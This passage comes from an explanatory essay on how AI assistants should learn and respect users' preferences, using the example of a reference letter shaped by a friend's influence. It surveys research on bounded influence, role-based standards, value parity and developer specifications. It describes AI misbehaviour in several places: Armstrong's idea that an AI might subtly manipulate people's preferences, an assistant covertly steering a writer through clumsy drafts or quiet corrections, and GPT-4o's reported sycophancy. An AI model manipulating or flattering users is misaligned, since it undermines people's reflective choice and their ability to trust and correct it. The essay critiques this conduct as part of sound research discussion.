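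Bounded influence is meant to prevent this. Suppose the writer would be candid in 30% of letters without the assistant, but the assistant's advice raises the chance to 35%, 40%, 45% and 50% over four letters. The gaps of 5, 10, 15 and 20 points add up to 50, so the assistant would breach a total limit of 40 at the fourth letter. Kanwal and Tran add a second limit to slow down change, but as written it caps the size of the gap at any moment, so a cap of 15 points would still let the assistant shift the writer by 15 points in the first letter.

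These sums also depend on what the researchers compare the assistant with. In education, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing it with a human tutor instead of with no intervention. If the comparison for the letter were a blunt colleague who always urges candour, a shift of 20 points might count as no influence. Their proposal is an untested formal sketch, and it leaves others to choose the limits and the measures of change.

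Kanwal and Tran also discuss a stricter rule by Carroll and colleagues, which permits a system to act only if the result is at least as good as inaction according to every set of preferences the person might come to have. Inaction always passes this test, and they expect that a system following the rule would often do nothing. For example, an assistant could hardly ever draft a reference letter, since the writer might come to regret almost any version.

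### Paternalism and manipulation

A parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate overrules something the child really wants, for the child's own good. Infante and colleagues observe that paternalism towards adults looks milder when the paternalist calls their choices mistakes, because the paternalist then seems to be helping them get what they wanted all along. An assistant that says the writer doesn't really want a warm letter makes its own paternalism look milder in the same way. It would be more honest for the assistant to say that the letter could mislead the employer, and then let the writer respond.

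People also care about how their preferences change, and Franklin and colleagues call this kind of preference a preference-change preference. They cite the view that influence is manipulative if it doesn't engage a person's capacity for reflective choice. Someone might be happy to become more candid by thinking about whom their letters affect, but object to an assistant that steered them there by making every warm draft slightly clumsy, even if both led to the same letters.

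Armstrong expects people to reject a machine's account of what they really prefer simply because a machine is imposing it. He suggests involving them in constructing the account, but also that an AI might subtly manipulate their preferences towards it if there were good reason to think the result safe. Manipulating people would remove the best check on the account, because a person's objection may be the only sign that it is wrong. People who discovered the manipulation would also have good reason to distrust the AI.

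An assistant can avoid much of this by saying what it has changed and why. Suppose it suspects that the writer would disown their fear of the friend's anger. If it quietly makes the letter candid and is wrong, the writer may send it without reading closely and lose a friend, a harm of 10. If it leaves the letter warm when the suspicion was right, the writer regrets it, a harm of 2. Asking takes time and causes annoyance, a harm of 0.5. If the suspicion has a 70% chance of being right, the expected harm is 3 for quiet correction, 1.4 for leaving the letter alone and 0.5 for asking. Quiet correction would be better than asking only if the assistant were more than 95% sure.

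The figures are invented, but an assistant needs high confidence before correcting a writer whenever a wrong correction would do much more harm than a question. Greater confidence wouldn't justify a correction if the assistant has understood the writer's values correctly and disagrees with them.

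## When should an AI system leave a resolution out of its model?

An assistant can try to ignore the warm letter instead of copying or correcting it. One way is to treat the friend's influence as noise, subtract it from the writer's choices, and keep what remains as the writer's preference. The other is to draw no conclusion about how the writer ranks honesty and loyalty, follow standards that suit an assistant, and leave the conflict to the writer.

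### Subtracting the audience

In the audience-term model, the writer's preference for candour was +0.85 in confidential letters and shifted by −1.69 (the audience term) when the friend would read the letter. A learner that sets the audience term to zero applies the +0.85 to every letter. If fear of the friend's anger explains the whole shift, the writer would also apply +0.85 to every letter without that fear.

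But the same letters fit a writer moved by 0.69 points of fear and 1 point of concern for the friend's feelings. Removing only the fear would leave this writer at 0.85 − 1, or −0.15, a slight preference for warmth when the friend will read the letter. Setting the whole term to zero also removes the concern, so the assistant drafts a candid letter for someone who would have leaned towards warmth even without fear. With these numbers, setting the term to zero favours the right letter only if fear accounts for more than half of the shift, and the learner can't work out fear's share from the letters.

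Dropping the suspect letters has the same flaw. A learner that excludes every letter the friend would read, and learns only from the confidential ones, again arrives at +0.85. If it uses that figure to draft a letter the friend will read, it assumes that the friend's presence shouldn't matter. Dropping the data is neutral only if the learner also stops making predictions about the situations that data covered.

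Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish instrumental social influences from constitutive ones. A person may follow a norm merely because it is convenient, but a parent's concern for a child is part of what the parent values. Leaving that concern out of a model would therefore remove one of the parent's aims, which is not true of a norm followed for convenience. Fear of an angry phone call seems instrumental, but some people value their good name for its own sake. Even a system that correctly identified a wish for approval could delete something the writer cares about by leaving that wish out.

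### Where subtraction is safer

Subtraction is easier to defend when the audience has no bearing on what the system is meant to learn. Suppose a company pays annotators to mark the better of two chatbot answers, and a supervisor can see who chose what. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that such annotators are usually judging whether an answer meets a standard, such as being helpful or truthful, rather than reporting what they themselves want. The supervisor's approval isn't part of that standard, and nobody's feelings depend on the rating as the friend's depend on the letter.

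Suppose these annotators choose the more cautious answer 70% of the time when the supervisor can see their names and 55% of the time when they are anonymous. The audience term is then 0.65, and subtracting it reduces the score difference in favour of caution from 0.85 to 0.20. The developer needs some anonymous ratings to estimate the term, and could instead collect all ratings anonymously. It should also include some questions with known answers to check how supervision affects accuracy. If annotators catch more factual errors when supervised, subtracting the supervisor's influence would make the reward model worse.

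Leaving a resolution out can also help a system that combines several people's wishes. Suppose Ana wants Thai food, while Ben and Cleo would rather have pizza but say "Thai" to please Ana. A system that takes all three at their word counts Ana's preference three times. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call preferences that concern only a person's own welfare "welfare preferences", and note that the classic mathematical argument for adding up preferences applies most naturally to these. But the system must first find out why Ben and Cleo said "Thai", and a group of friends might reasonably prefer pleasing Ana to eating what most of them would like best.

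### Standards that suit the role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue against inferring the user's ranking in the harder cases. They accept that a learned reward works well for narrow tasks like buying groceries, where people usually know how much quality they would give up for a lower price. But a general assistant works across many settings over a long period, so it encounters several sets of preferences in the same person. Something other than preferences has to determine which set it should serve.

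They propose aligning the assistant with the standards of its role. On their account, a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person wants or carry a preference from one setting into another without good reason. When a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision without taking a view on which option is best. It respects the person's values, which can take priority over an immediate request, and lets those values develop without manipulating them. It also respects other people, and may refuse requests that would harm them. It still has to learn each user's preferences, but it learns separately how to assist.

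Such an assistant might offer two truthful drafts of the reference letter, one warm and one franker, and explain how the friend and the employer would probably react to each. If the writer picks the warm draft, the assistant helps finish it but doesn't record that this user puts loyalty above honesty, or assume the same choice for the next reference.

Developers could train an assistant to do this with existing methods, because annotators already judge answers against standards. Deciding who sets the standards is harder. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a relevant stake to negotiate them, and they explain why counting preferences isn't enough. Most users might say they would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories, but the copyright holders could reasonably object, so a fair procedure might give them a veto. With references, applicants may far outnumber employers, and a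 majority might favour letters that hide serious faults. Employers could reasonably object to false statements, though perhaps not to a letter that dwells on someone's strengths.

An assistant can't completely avoid influencing the writer, because it has to show one draft first and people tend to accept defaults. If it doesn't infer a resolution, it won't build one into later letters, but the current letter still won't be neutral.

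### Returning hard choices to people

The philosopher Ruth Chang also wants machines to leave some choices to people, but her reason concerns values themselves. Chang argues that two options can be "on a par", where neither is better and yet they aren't equally good. If the warm and candid letters were exactly equal, slightly improving the warm one's closing paragraph should make it the better letter. If it doesn't, the letters may be on a par. In that case, more information wouldn't reveal a better one, and the writer has to decide what to stand for.

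*Aligning AI with Human Values* (Chang, 2025), a workshop draft, proposes a design with three main features. The system would process information about values directly instead of relying on measurable stand-ins. It would use many small algorithms, each for a set of choices in which the same things matter. When it met a genuinely hard choice, it would ask a human and take the response into account, since Chang thinks people's values evolve through such choices.

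Chang illustrates the danger of stand-ins with a recruitment tool that Amazon built to find the best applicants. It favoured applicants who resembled successful past employees, most of whom were men, and marked down CVs that mentioned things like captaining a women's chess club. A learner that judges new letters by a writer's past ones could make a similar mistake. Chang also doubts that idealised preferences would help, because a narcissist could correct all his factual errors, become perfectly consistent and still care only about himself.

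Recognising a hard choice from behaviour would be difficult. In the noisy-choice formula with a β of 1, a writer who finds the two letters equally good picks the warm one half the time, and improving it by half a point raises that to 62%. If the letters are on a par, the improvement might leave the rate near 50%. An assistant would need more than 100 letters to tell these rates apart with reasonable confidence. In the kidney experiments, people's answers wavered most on close choices, but that doesn't show whether the options were nearly equal or on a par. An assistant could ask whether the choice feels hard, but a writer under a friend's influence may not feel torn.

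Even if the system returns the choice to the writer, the friend will still read the letter, and the writer may choose warmth for the same reason as before. If the system then treats that choice as evidence of how the writer's values have evolved, the socially driven resolution goes back into the model. To leave it out, the system would have to hand over the decision and either not learn from it or at least find out why the writer made it.

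### Asking when choices and reasons disagree

An assistant that asks about every choice would soon become tiresome, so it needs a way to pick its questions. It could ask when people's choices don't fit the reasons they give. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) explored this using a 2020 survey on energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. The 1,376 participants divided 100 points among six policies, and 876 explained at least one choice in writing. Annotators had already labelled the values in these explanations, and the researchers used the five most common: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination.

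The simplest method ranks a person's values using only the points they gave to policies. It treats a value as relevant to a policy if at least 20 explanations across the whole survey linked the two, then scores each value by adding up the points the person gave to the relevant policies. In one of the researchers' examples, cost-effectiveness scores 100, cooperation 80, nature 70, leadership 60 and self-determination 30.

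Another method gives priority to the person's own explanations. Suppose this person gave 30 points to letting the market decide and mentioned only leadership as the reason. The method then stops crediting those 30 points to any value ranked above leadership. That single remark lowers cost-effectiveness to 70 and cooperation to 50, which moves cooperation from second place to fourth.

To compare the methods, two evaluators read participants' choices and explanations and judged which of two values mattered more to each person. They agreed on only 122 of the 269 comparisons they both made. On those 122, a method that used both choices and explanations matched the evaluators 2.64 times as well as one that used only choices. A method that used only explanations did nearly as well as the combined one.

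This comparison is biased in favor of the explanations. Cost-effectiveness was relevant to all six policies, so the method based on choices ranked it first for every participant, however they divided their points. The evaluators also read the explanations before judging, and nobody asked the participants whether the rankings were right.

Liscio and colleagues then tested a strategy for deciding whom to ask. The system would find the people whose choices implied a ranking most different from the one their explanations implied, and ask them whether it had understood their explanations correctly. If it had, it could invite them to reflect, change their choices or add reasons. The experiment covered only the check on explanations, and it simulated people's answers by looking up the annotators' labels. The strategy did about as well as picking people at random or picking the explanations that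 the language model was least sure about. It tended to select people who had written little and whose rankings had many ties. Their large mismatches may only have meant that the system had little information about them.

The approach also assumes that if a value drove someone's choice, it will appear in their explanation. This is most doubtful when people resolve a conflict for social reasons. If a writer sends a warm letter but gives the assistant a principled-sounding explanation about honesty, a system that trusts explanations over choices would conclude that the writer put honesty first. The mismatch is still a good reason to ask the writer about it, provided the assistant doesn't decide beforehand whether the letter or the explanation reflects what the writer values.

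### What developers tell their models to do

The largest developers have published documents that describe how their models should behave, and these apply directly to the letter. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic tells its model Claude to respect users' right to make decisions within their own lives, while voicing any concerns. Claude should also consider users' long-term flourishing, avoid flattery, and encourage only the kinds of reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. But it shouldn't make too many assumptions about what someone "really" wants, and should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

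OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) aimed to maximise users' autonomy as far as was safe and feasible. In October 2026 the company reorganised the document around five values, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Another is care, which includes following relevant social and professional norms.

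*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the new Spec that comes close to the problem of the letter. In it, OpenAI warns against a model that seeks only immediate approval and against one that privately decides what a person really wants. Its example is a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility and help the user reflect, but it must not treat a decision it predicts as one the user has already made.

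OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that, on contested questions, models shouldn't choose which instructions to obey based on their own view of what is good for society. If someone wants a business plan for a tobacco company, for example, the model should write it without first demanding an ethical justification. Objectivity is the default, and users can change it only by explicit instruction, so a model shouldn't shift towards a user's opinions just because it has noticed them. Anthropic similarly warns Claude that people find moralising and paternalism disrespectful.

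Neither company adopts a single response to socially driven resolutions. The table applies some of their guidance to the letter.

| Guidance | Applied to the letter | Response it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: respect decisions within the user's own purview | Write the warm letter, and mention any concern | Reproduce |
| OpenAI: use past conversations to understand preferences | Start from a warm draft if the user usually wants one | Reproduce |
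| Anthropic: consider the user's long-term flourishing | Point out that the user may regret giving in | Correct, with the user's agreement |
| OpenAI: raise overlooked consequences | Point out that the employer will rely on the letter | Correct, with the user's agreement |
| Anthropic: ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous | Ask how frank the letter should be | Leave out |
| OpenAI: don't treat a predicted decision as made | Don't record that the user "really" wants candour | Leave out |

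The two warnings against flattery don't neatly fit any of these responses. They rule out praising the friend's work because the writer hopes to hear it, but they let the assistant help with a warm letter. Anthropic also asks Claude to consider people it isn't working for, such as the other side in a negotiation, and to be honest with them. The employer is in a similar position, which supports keeping false statements out of the letter.

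Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in difficult cases. The angry email illustrates this, since most people would agree that a pause is wise. But a writer who reflects on a warm letter may still want to send it, and the table doesn't specify how many times an assistant should raise the employer's interests before dropping the matter.

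Models also don't always behave as their developers intend. *SpecEval* (2025) reports that an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o sycophantic, even though the Spec prohibited this. In March 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its models still didn't fully follow the Spec, partly because training can teach unintended behaviour, and published tests to track the gaps.

### The price of asking and of agreeing

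Questions take time, and Liscio and colleagues note that the extra effort may put people off taking part. In the earlier example, an assistant had to be more than 95% sure before switching to candour without asking. On the same figures (a harm of 0.5 for asking and 2 for a warm letter the writer regrets), it should ask before keeping the warm draft only if the chance of regret is above 25%. A manager who writes thirty references a year would probably tire of an assistant that asked again each time, and might tell it to remember their answer. That instruction would be better evidence of what the manager wants from the assistant than a pattern in their old letters, though it could still go out of date.

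Role standards shift some of this work from users to the people who negotiate the standards. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) supports such standards for settings like hospitals, where nurses may emphasize holistic care and physicians accurate diagnosis, and pooling everyone's preferences would blur the difference. But Li warns that communities then have to produce and communicate their values, which is easier for communities that have institutions to do it. Groups without such institutions may end up with standards that others wrote, and the process could worsen existing inequalities.

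The people affected by the current documents haven't agreed to them in the way Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose. OpenAI lets any employee suggest changes to the Spec and gathers feedback from the public, but people at the company approve the final text. Applicants and employers have no veto over how its models write references.

The participants in a broader negotiation would also face social pressure, because others would hear what they said. If managers met to agree on standards for references, some might publicly endorse strict candour while privately hoping to keep helping their friends, much as Kuran's citizens voice support for a government they dislike. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that oppressive norms can shape an individual's preferences, and the same norms could shape an agreement among many individuals. The assistant would then avoid inferring one writer's socially driven resolution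 but follow one that a whole profession had reached. A secret ballot on the standards would reduce that pressure, and publishing the result would let a writer who disagreed argue for a change.
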